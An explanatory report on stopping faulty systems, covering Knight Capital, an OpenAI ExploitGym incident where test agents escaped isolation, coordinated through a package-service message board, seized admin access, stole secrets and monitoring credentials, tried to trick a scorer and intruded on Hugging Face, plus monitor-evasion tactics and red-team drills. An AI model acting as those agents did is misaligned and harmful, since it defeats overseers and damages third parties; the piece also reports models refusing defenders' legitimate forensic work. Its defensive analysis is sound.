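Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

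A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded so it would stop when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

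When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders to exchanges long after it had filled the customers' requests. Another part of Knight's system registered that the requests were complete, but it couldn't pass this on to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer requests led to more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each request. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

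The warnings had begun at about 8:01 a.m. By the time the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system had sent 97 automatic emails to a group of staff, naming the router and giving the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Anyone who knew that Knight had abandoned Power Peg nine years earlier would have had good reason to ask why it was appearing in error messages, though they might not have guessed that hundreds of millions of dollars were at risk.

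The faulty trades were much easier to notice. As the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limit, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also wasn't connected to the system that sent orders, so exceeding the limit didn't stop them. The account collected trades from several sources, so it was hard to tell where the faulty ones were coming from.

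Knight's engineers then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still had the old code underneath, so they began making the same mistake as the eighth. Instead of trying to repair the system, the engineers should have contained the damage by disconnecting the router, which they could have done without understanding the fault. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

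### What a stop would have saved Knight

The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, so they grew by an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic stop at the account's $2 million limit would have tripped in less than a second. The account also held ordinary trades, so a limit that low might have caused false alarms. A stop at $100 million would have left plenty of room for those trades and still have tripped after about 40 seconds. If the losses had grown in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million by then.

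Trading was probably less steady than this, but a $100 million stop would still have tripped within seven minutes if the positions had grown at a tenth of the average speed at first.

A better check, which Knight's router lacked, would have compared the shares leaving the router with the shares customers had ordered. A router has no legitimate reason to trade more than its customers asked for, so a mismatch would have worked as a tripwire without anyone having to decide how large a loss to allow.

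People could have saved most of the money too. If someone had disconnected the router five minutes after the opening, the loss might have been around $50 million, again assuming steady growth. Senior staff noticed the growing positions early enough to do this, but they had no rule to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards.

Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded a limit on profits and losses. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that desk's system but did not ask whether its other routes to the market had the same weakness. Its reviews mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked, so they could not have revealed that the router lacked one.

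Rule 15c3-5 required brokers to have automatic limits on their orders, and Knight's managers believed the firm complied. In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### OpenAI's alert of 27 June

The tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion used ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them without its usual safeguards against such work, to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. But they could all reach a service that supplied software packages, and in May some agents in training had begun leaving each other notes there. OpenAI says that by about 26 May one of its teams had noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using this improvised message board.

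On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network by agents looking for connections they could use. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. But the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before the alert. They kept it for more than a week and overloaded the service until it failed late on 4 July. While repairing it on 5 July, responders found the unauthorised access, took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. The agents lost their access only because the service broke down, much as David Kennedy's customer reportedly noticed its intruders only when its systems began to fail.

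The decision of 27 June is easier to understand given that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so an alert about one behaving like an attacker has an obvious innocent explanation. But this alert should have worried the staff, because the agents were scanning the company's own network, which was outside their task. A rule that paused any run after activity beyond its assigned target would have paused these runs without anyone having to judge the agents' intentions.

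### The restart on 7 July

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI cut the agents off on 5 July, but the break-in still happened because the tests resumed two days later. By then OpenAI had rebuilt the package service, blocked the flaws the agents had used and removed a password they had shared. Agents reached the internet again in the first minutes of 8 July, and that afternoon they set up a new message board in a different part of the service.

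The repairs addressed the agents' methods but did not stop them from cooperating. OpenAI says that when the leaders responsible for incident response dealt with the July outage, they did not know that the message board existed or how significant the communication between agents was. The responders who investigated the alert had identified the board on 27 June, but this finding, the most important one, did not reach the people who approved the restart.

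The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that started on or after 7 July. If OpenAI had kept ExploitGym off until it understood how the agents were communicating, it would probably have prevented the July break-in. A stop therefore needs a condition for restarting as well as for stopping. US exchanges had a similar problem in August 2015, when trading in some funds resumed after a fixed five minutes and halted again almost immediately.

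### A weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had no part in these decisions, and its time to respond began later, when the agents first obtained confidential information from its machines early on Saturday 11 July.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Time since the first leak |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face machine reveals confidential settings to the agents | |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine | 11 hours 29 minutes |
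| 11 July, 22:43 | A stolen credential gives them administrator access to several groups of machines | 18 hours 5 minutes |
| 13 July, 00:50 | They copy private source code | 44 hours 12 minutes |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Their last recorded action, after the security team cuts network access | 57 hours 36 minutes |

The times of the administrator access and the last action come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The other times come from OpenAI's table of events.

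The defenders had a lot of time, even though the agents were fast. A response within 11 hours would have come before the first command, and one within 44 hours would have protected the source code. The agents copied private test data earlier, on the Sunday, but still many hours after the first leak. An ordinary security team could have met these deadlines if someone had recognised the alarm on Saturday and been free to cut the network connection.

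Hugging Face says its AI system caught the intrusion by connecting several signals. noze reports that security tools produced signals during the attack, but that nothing raised their priority as it should have or connected them in time. Both accounts could be right if the system connected the signals late.

Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the alarm didn't page anyone promptly during the weekend of the attack, although the company didn't say so directly in its disclosure. If so, calling a responder on Saturday afternoon would have helped more than faster sensors.

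The agents saw five datasets of solutions to cybersecurity challenges and downloaded four private code repositories, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its customers use. The damage could have been much worse, since agents trying to do harm would have had more than a day to use the same access.

### The alert of 19 July

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI still didn't know its agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had seen any of its data. Meanwhile, agents were still attacking OpenAI's own research systems.

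At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests from accounts connected to the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. The table shows what a stop 30 minutes after the alert could have changed.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert | |
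| 12:33 | *A stop after 30 minutes would have come here* | 30 minutes |
| 14:43 | Agents steal credentials and read 956 stored secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 15:59 | They gain full control of an underlying machine | 3 hours 56 minutes |
| 16:48 | They create an administrator account | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 17:00 | They have taken over parts of the test's own equipment | 4 hours 57 minutes |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
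| 00:55 on 20 July | Responders delete the administrator account | 12 hours 52 minutes |

Stopping the runs at 12:33 would have prevented the theft of the secrets, more than two hours later, and everything listed after it. Even if the responders had taken two and a half hours to stop the runs, they would have been in time. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool, which might have let the agents interfere with later alarms.

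It would not have helped Hugging Face, where the agents had taken their last action six days earlier. It also would not have undone the 13 July theft of a key that controlled access to OpenAI's package service. Other agents found that key among leftover files on 19 July and used it to regain administrator access.

The calculation also assumes that responders would have known what to stop. OpenAI linked the alert to ExploitGym only after some investigation. A stop within 30 minutes might therefore have had to cover every test that could reach the package service, including many harmless ones. That would have wasted some computing time and annoyed some researchers, but it would have been much less disruptive than replacing hundreds of secrets and rebuilding a group of machines.

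Containment continued after the runs were stopped. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported that all activity by the main model's family had been shut down by 23 July, but it then found another copy and shut it down on 29 July. To stop a model quickly, a company needs an up-to-date list of everywhere the model is running.

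OpenAI discovered the connection with Hugging Face partly by luck. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). OpenAI made the matter public on 21 July and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

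All three OpenAI alerts fell on a weekend, as did most of the activity at Hugging Face. The 19 July alert came just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Three alerts are too few to show a pattern, but agents, unlike people, work at the same pace all week. A company should therefore measure its response time on weekends as well as on weekdays.

### Safety filters that blocked the defenders

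AI saved Hugging Face days of work once the investigation began, but its staff had trouble finding a model they could use. They had to submit thousands of real attack commands for analysis, and the safety filters on commercial models blocked many of the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. According to noze, the models that refused included Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

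The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company. With the model's help, staff decoded traffic that they couldn't read by simply searching the logs, and found four times as many stolen secrets as they had by searching. This mattered for containment because the intruder could keep using any stolen secret that the company didn't replace.

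The refusals came after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, so they didn't delay the first alarm, but they did affect the work of finding out what the agents had taken and which credentials to replace. That work is also urgent, because an intruder may return with any credential that still works.

In this case the filters restricted only the victim, because OpenAI had turned them off for the attacking agents during the test. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, and that seems right. The filters do restrict criminals who use those models, and an open-weight model that helps a defender will also help an attacker.

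AI companies could approve known security teams in advance and relax the filters for them. Attackers would then have a reason to steal the approved accounts, so those accounts would need strong protection. Until such an arrangement is reliable, Hugging Face advises companies to choose a capable model that runs on their own machines and have it ready before an attack. Otherwise, they may discover during an intrusion that the model is too weak or that they lack the hardware to run it.

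### What outside investigators could check

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most seem to have wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers.

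Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that more than 50 agents had posted on the board within a few hours of the first message. Stopping one agent after that would have achieved little, because others could read what it had found and continue. A stop has to cover all the agents that share information, which in practice may mean every run of the same test or the same model.

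The agents were supposed to be isolated, so a message board among them was reason enough to stop the tests, and OpenAI's responders had seen one on 27 June. Nobody needed to read all 70,000 messages, and people could not have kept up by reading. At ten seconds a message, it would take one person about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks.

The investigators could see much of the agents' reasoning but little of how the company made decisions. They spent six days at OpenAI over several visits and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned improvements. Greenblatt adds that they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

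The account of how OpenAI's staff handled each alert therefore comes from OpenAI, which hired CrowdStrike to validate its main findings. OpenAI had reasons to present itself well, but it included several embarrassing details in its report, such as the decision of 27 June, and admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because the company didn't know about the break-in for a week. This is a fair description of 11 to 18 July, but not of 27 June. The monitoring worked that day and the responders understood much of what they saw, so better monitoring would not have corrected the decision made that day.

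### Making the stop the default

OpenAI's new rules set a target of alerting staff to a problem within 30 minutes and give them another 30 to rule out a false alarm. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. When OpenAI published its report in August 2026, it was also building software to end a test automatically if nobody responded within a short time.

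Under the new rules, a severe alert leads to a pause unless someone can show that the alert is harmless, whereas in June the run would continue unless someone decided that it was dangerous enough to stop. A responder who is unsure at three in the morning no longer has to choose between disrupting a colleague's research and taking a risk, because the rules require a pause.

If both periods had run their full length on 19 July, the pause would have come at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. The timetable is therefore fast enough for a repeat of July's events. It may be too slow for agents that set out to do damage, because an hour is twice CrowdStrike's average breakout time and more than four times as long as the reported attack on Kennedy's customer.

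OpenAI could save most of that hour by pausing a test as soon as a severe alert appears and investigating afterwards. Pausing a test by mistake wastes some computing time, so by the cost formula for alarms, pausing is worthwhile even if most alerts are false. A company would need stronger evidence before pausing an agent that was serving customers.

The new rules might not have changed the decision on 27 June. The responders identified the cause of the alert fairly well, and someone in their position might reasonably call a scan by a hacking test a false alarm. Knowing which agents caused an alert isn't enough to call it false, so the rules will help only if "false" means that the agents were allowed to do what they did.

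OpenAI's other planned change may therefore matter more. It is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must report to specialists or senior colleagues, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Both had happened by 27 June. Such a list would have required the on-call staff to report what they knew about the message board, and the people who approved the restart might then have heard about it.

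OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. The company reached that conclusion after studying the attack in detail, when it knew what to look for, and the outside investigators did not test it. Even if the claim is correct, a page is only an alarm, and OpenAI's staff had already received an alarm two weeks before the break-in.

Different people can hold the authority to stop and the authority to restart. OpenAI says it will clarify who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve their return to service. A sensible arrangement would let any on-call responder stop a test without permission, and without blame if the alarm proves false. Restarting could require a more senior person to confirm that somebody has explained the original behaviour, including any part the repairs didn't address. On 7 July, a check like that would have prompted someone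 to ask why isolated agents were writing to each other.

Automatic termination can stop a test when nobody responds to the alarm, but the alarm still has to go off. Agents that had stolen a monitoring tool's credentials might be able to silence the alarm. A company can guard against this by giving each test permission to run for a short period, such as 15 minutes, and renewing it only while an independent system confirms that the monitor is working. If the monitor fails or the agents disable it, the permission expires and the test stops, even if nobody has noticed the problem.

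## Testing the defence against attackers who adapt

Agents can silence an alarm by stealing a monitoring tool's credentials, but many attackers don't need to tamper with the defence at all. They work out what it measures and do harm in a way it doesn't measure. A company can't tell whether its defence would stop these attackers if it has tested it only against accidents or against attackers who know nothing about it.

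### Staying below the threshold

When a computer loses a batch of the messages it is sending over the internet, it treats the loss as a sign that the line is full and waits at least a second before trying again. Kuzmanovic and Knightly (2003), in *Low-Rate TCP-Targeted Denial of Service Attacks*, showed that an attacker could keep a victim waiting almost permanently by timing short bursts of traffic to meet each retry. In a test between two Swiss cities, the attacker's traffic averaged 909 kilobits a second, less than a tenth of what the victim's line could carry. It cut the victim's download speed by 88%, from 9.8 megabits a second to 1.2.

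In simulations, a router designed to slow down unusually heavy senders did not detect the attack, because it measured each sender's traffic over a fairly long period and the bursts averaged out to very little. A shorter period would have caught them, but legitimate traffic also comes in bursts, so the router would have penalised many legitimate senders. Randomising the waiting time helped only partly. Kuzmanovic and Knightly calculated that with waits spread between 1 and 1.5 seconds, victims would still get only a sixth to a third of their normal traffic.

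A limit that averages over a long period can miss a burst, and one that covers only the last few seconds can miss a slow theft. Using two token buckets, one for each period, reduces both problems.

### Finding something the limit doesn't count

HTTP/2, a standard that most websites use, lets a browser send many requests at once. Servers cap how many can be open at the same time, often at 100. A browser can also cancel a request, for example when the reader scrolls past a picture, and a cancelled request immediately stops counting towards the cap. In August 2023 attackers began sending requests and cancelling them straight away. They never reached the cap, but the servers had already started work on every request.

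This attack, Rapid Reset, peaked at 201 million requests a second against Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset* (2023) reports that it used only about 20,000 machines, or roughly 10,000 requests a second each. Google saw a peak of 398 million, compared with 46 million in the largest attack of the year before (Kiner and April, 2023, *Google mitigated the largest DDoS attack to date*). The damage was modest, with about 1% of requests through Cloudflare failing during the first wave and about 12% for a few seconds at the worst moment.

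One of Cloudflare's first remedies, lowering the cap to 64, hurt honest users. Many browsers assume a cap of 100 and don't wait to receive the server's actual limit. When a page full of pictures prompted a browser to send 100 requests, the server refused 36 of them. Another safeguard treated the refusals as misbehaviour and closed the connection, so the page didn't load. Cloudflare put the cap back to 100 and extended its defences to watch for abusive cancellations instead.

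In 2025 researchers at Tel Aviv University found a variant of Rapid Reset, MadeYouReset, in which the attacker provokes the server into cancelling the requests itself. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, explains that many servers recorded these requests as closed but kept working on them. A developer of the Go programming language says software written in Go was unaffected because the Go team had responded to Rapid Reset by capping the number of requests actually being processed, regardless of who had cancelled them. Forster, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *MadeYouReset*, say that most major servers already had substantial protection from earlier work, including the defences built against Rapid Reset in 2023.

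Go's limit worked because it counted the work that overloads a server. A company that wants to protect its customer database should likewise count the records that leave it. Capping the number of searches would offer little protection, since one search might return a million records.

### Looking like an ordinary user

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, broke into American water, energy, transport and communications networks. Axios' *China had "persistent" access to U.S. critical infrastructure* (2024) reports that the group relied heavily on stolen administrator passwords and could have disrupted critical energy and water controls. Once inside, it used administrators' everyday tools. Security staff call this "living off the land", and it leaves scanners very little to find because there may be no malicious program on the machine.

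The group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. It also studied each organisation before breaking in and adapted its methods to what it found, according to *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* from ASD's ACSC, the Australian agency that co-wrote the official warning. The American authorities eventually found and removed intrusions in several sectors, but Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency, said these were probably "the tip of the iceberg" (TSA, 2024).

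AI monitors have a similar problem, since an attacker can mislead them with an action that looks like part of the job.

### Fake orders in the futures market

Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from his parents' home in London, made money by *spoofing*, which means placing orders that you intend to cancel. Many sell orders make other traders expect the price to fall, so they sell too. The spoofer can then buy cheaply and cancel the fake orders.

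One of Sarao's programs placed 19,888 such orders, and only 90 were even partly filled. The CFTC's *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) puts his profit from that program at $9.67 million at least. Sarao also asked a programmer to make it easy to vary the size of his orders so that people wouldn't notice what he was doing.

Sarao's fake orders were visible in the record of order changes. On 4 May 2010, he accounted for about 42% of all changes to E-mini orders, measured by number of contracts. Two days later, on the day of the Flash Crash, he accounted for more than half. These figures come from an FBI agent's affidavit in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Navinder Singh Sarao* (2015). A count of completed trades would have missed the fake orders, just as the cap on open requests missed the cancelled ones.

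The futures exchange CME contacted Sarao in March 2009 about orders he had entered and cancelled before the market opened. A year later it complained to his broker about his cancellations, and the broker's staff could see that he was using an automated program. A German exchange asked questions in July 2010. Sarao replied that he entered and deleted every order by hand, and he kept spoofing until at least 2014. Prosecutors charged him in February 2015, almost six years after CME first contacted him.

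Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 and agreed to hand over $12.9 million (Fortune, 2016). He later received a year of house arrest, after prosecutors praised his help with other cases (Bloomberg's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*).

Surveillance improved in the meantime. CME Group adopted a rule in September 2014 that explicitly banned spoofing. The CFTC, the US futures regulator, set up a task force and began searching market data for suspicious patterns. *Statement of CFTC Director of Enforcement James McDonald* (McDonald, 2018) announced several cases, some of which the CFTC found through these searches. The CFTC filed roughly six manipulation cases a year between 2009 and 2017, and 26 in the 2018 financial year (CFTC). This increase shows more enforcement but does not necessarily mean that spoofing declined.

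In July 2026, CME Group clarified that traders may not deliberately structure the data they send in order to delay the exchange's systems (CME Group, 2026). The CFTC is building AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

### What hiding costs the attacker

An attacker who stays below a limit usually has to work more slowly. An intruder who can copy 400 customer records a second could steal a database of 240,000 in ten minutes. If the company limits each login to 1,000 records an hour, the same theft takes ten days.

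The extra days are valuable only if someone uses them. Suppose the company reviews its logs at the end of each day, with the same chance of spotting the theft each time, and cuts the intruder off as soon as it does:

| Chance of spotting the theft at each review | Chance of stopping it before the last record goes | Average number of records lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 229,000 |
| 10% | 61% | 156,000 |
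| 30% | 96% | 78,000 |
| 50% | 99.8% | 48,000 |

If each review has only a 1% chance of finding the intruder, the limit achieves almost nothing. Volt Typhoon's five years undetected suggest that some organisations would do even worse, since an intruder facing an independent 1% chance of discovery every day would almost certainly not last that long. But the daily chances may not be independent. If a company's reviews never look at what administrators do, repeating them won't improve the chance of finding the intruder.

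The table also assumes that discovery leads to containment. In Sarao's case, exchanges asked the right questions early and the spoofing continued for years.

Hiding doesn't always slow the attacker down. The low-rate attack used less than a tenth of the line's capacity and still blocked most of the victim's traffic, because the router measured average traffic rather than the harm. An intruder can also spend years preparing quietly for an attack that takes minutes. Volt Typhoon's access might have let it disrupt a water system this way, and a limit on copying files would not have prevented that.

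Waiting is probably easier for an AI agent than for a human criminal. An agent can check once an hour for ten days without getting bored, and its operator can attack other companies in the meantime.

### Many slow agents at once

Separate limits add up, so an attacker with 1,440 logins, each taking 1,000 records an hour, can finish the theft in ten minutes again. A second limit on the database as a whole, here 30,000 records an hour, restores much of the delay:

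| Logins the attacker controls | Time with a limit on each login | Shortest time with a limit on the total as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 10 days |
| 24 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 240 | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| 700 | 21 minutes | 8 hours |
| 1,440 | 10 minutes | 8 hours |

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so the larger numbers are plausible, although the agents did not each have a separate login. Low-rate attacks have also been split up, as in the experiments in Zhang's *Low Rate TCP Targeted DoS Attack Disrupts Internet Routing*, where several machines coordinated against a single connection between internet routers.

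To measure a total, a company needs one counter that covers every route to the data. If the website, the mobile app and staff tools each keep a separate count, an attacker can use all three allowances. The counter also has to update quickly, or hundreds of agents could act before it registers the first few.

Finding out who is behind the total is harder. CME's traders have to attach an identifying code to each order, which let investigators connect Sarao's orders. Internet addresses identify people much less reliably. Most of the new addresses Cloudflare saw in the Rapid Reset attacks disappeared soon afterwards, so a long block would mainly have affected whoever used those addresses next. Several people can also share one address. Companies that run AI agents could give each agent its own identity and record which person or task started it, so that a limit could cover everything one task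 had launched.

Adding up activity can also reveal an attack that no single account would show. Suppose each of 1,000 logins normally reads about 20 records an hour, with a standard deviation (a measure of ordinary variation) of 10. An attacker who takes five extra records an hour through each login adds only half a standard deviation, which nobody would notice. But the total rises by 5,000, while its standard deviation is only

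10 × √1,000 ≈ 316

so the rise is almost 16 standard deviations. This works because independent variations largely cancel out. They would not if all the staff were busy at the same time, such as at the end of the month, so the company should compare the total with similar days.

When an attack covers several companies, perhaps no one can see the total. Each victim sees only its own logins, and an AI company sees only the agents that use its models. They would have to share information to recognise many small thefts as one large one.

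### Should thresholds be secret?

An attacker who knows that the limit is 1,000 records an hour can take 999. If the limit is secret, the attacker has to leave a margin or test it, and testing may set off the alarm.

Changing the threshold helps more than hiding a fixed one. Suppose the company picks a new threshold at random each day, between 500 and 1,500 records an hour. An intruder who takes 1,000 an hour has a 50% chance of avoiding the alarm each day, and about a 0.1% chance of avoiding it for all ten days the theft requires. At 600 an hour, the theft takes 17 days and has a 17% chance of going unnoticed. The fastest rate that is certain to avoid the alarm is 500 an hour, at which the theft takes 20 days.

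A random limit can affect honest users whom a fixed limit would not. Someone who needs 800 records an hour would never exceed a fixed limit of 1,000, but would set off the random one on 30% of days. Honest software can run into trouble when it doesn't know the limit, as Cloudflare found with browsers. A former employee may also reveal a secret threshold, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Dozens of software makers could check their products for the MadeYouReset weakness because the Tel Aviv researchers reported it instead of keeping it secret.

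A reasonable compromise is to publish the limits that honest users have to plan around and keep private the lower thresholds that only trigger alerts to staff. Since a false alert doesn't block anyone, the company can vary those thresholds freely. Cryptographers have long designed systems to stay secure when the enemy knows everything except the key. A company should similarly make sure its defence still limits the damage if the thresholds leak.

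### Running the test

A red team can measure how much the defence depends on secrecy:

1. Choose a harm to simulate, such as copying 240,000 fake customer records, and agree on how to stop the exercise safely.
2. Give one team only what an outsider could learn. Give another the thresholds, the averaging periods and the types of decoy.
3. Let both teams try again after each failure, and give them many logins as well as one.
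4. Run some of the attacks without warning the staff on duty, including at weekends.
5. Record when the first alarm sounded, when someone decided to act, when the access really ended and how many records had gone by then.
6. After the defenders report that they have contained the attack, let the team try to get back in.

If the uninformed team gets 5,000 records and the informed one gets 200,000, the defence relies mostly on attackers not knowing how it works. If the alarm sounds within a minute but the team keeps its access for two days, better detection won't help much. The company should also count the honest users the defence blocked during the exercise, since a system that stops everybody would otherwise get a perfect score.

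The test should also check the defenders' own monitoring. During the Rapid Reset attacks, some errors did not appear on Cloudflare customers' dashboards because the failing requests never reached the program that wrote the logs.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a defence works. If a red team fails in all 20 of its attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, the rate at which 20 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. After 300 straight failures, that upper limit falls to 1%. AI agents make it practical to run hundreds of attempts, but 300 copies of one agent may all overlook the same weakness, so the company should also use different models and some human attackers. It should repeat the test whenever it changes a threshold, adds a route to the data or gives its own agents new permissions.

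## Preventing the defence from causing the damage

A defence that stops every attacker in a test can still do great harm in normal use. If it can shut down thousands of machines within minutes, a bug in its software can shut down thousands of healthy ones. An outsider who knows what triggers it may be able to do the same.

### The update that crashed 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike's security software watches for intruders on its customers' computers. In 2024 the company tested new versions on its own machines first, then released them to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company designed its updates about new attack techniques to keep up with attackers, so it didn't release them in stages.

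At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released one of these fast updates, and Windows machines that received it began to crash. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that the update hit about 8.5 million machines, an average of about 109,000 a minute over those 78 minutes. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines.

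Withdrawing the update protected machines that hadn't received it but didn't repair those that had. Many crashed again every time they restarted, so they couldn't simply download a correction. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number of machines to be back online.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the updates, which could specify 21 values for the program to check, and the program, which supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never had to look for it. The July update was the first to require a specific 21st value, which made the program read past the end of its list. Because the program ran in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too. CrowdStrike had an automatic checker for such updates, but it also assumed there would be 21 values.

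### Patching in a hurry

In November 2026 an internal network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) failed, causing three days of disruption. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed patches to PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and said some systems did "not come back up" after patching. The NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance, which is compatible with Clayton's explanation. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that AI had helped to find the PHP flaws.

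Hurried patching may have affected banks too. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked it to that week's banking outages. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug but did not say whether a patch had introduced it. There is better evidence that banks were under pressure to patch. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

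Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update, because attackers can exploit known flaws. He compares installing an urgent update to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. The comparison is fair, but updates can also be installed on a few machines at a time to limit the disruption.

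### When every generator protects itself

The CrowdStrike outage came from one company's mistake, but many separate safety devices contributed to the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 by disconnecting power plants in Spain. About 55 million people lost power.

Power plants disconnect automatically when the grid's voltage gets too high, since high voltage can damage equipment. But in Spain that day, each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains this "vicious circle" in terms of reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in a grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. The plants and the lines that carried their electricity had both been absorbing some, so when a plant disconnected, the grid lost the plant's absorption and some of the lines'.

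The largest disconnections came faster and faster:

| Time | What disconnected |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 megawatts across several provinces |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France |

The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single cause for the blackout. One problem was that Spain let its high-voltage grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, while the rules allowed some plants to disconnect at 435. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that some plants disconnected below the level the rules set, and that some did so instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. Enlit, a trade publication, adds that some devices measured the voltage away from the point where the plant joined the grid.

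The grid's emergency system worked as designed but didn't help, because it disconnects customers when there is too little electricity, and this collapse began with too much voltage. Disconnecting customers may have raised the voltage, because their equipment usually absorbs reactive power.

In *The SO presents its report* (2025), Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's grid, mostly blamed the power plants. It called the disconnection that started the collapse incorrect and said its own voltage-control equipment had worked properly. The European panel agreed that many plants had the wrong settings, but it also found that Red Eléctrica's staff had to manually switch on reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Plants could disconnect in a fraction of a second, faster than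 staff could respond. The panel therefore recommended automating the reactors as well as correcting the plants' settings.

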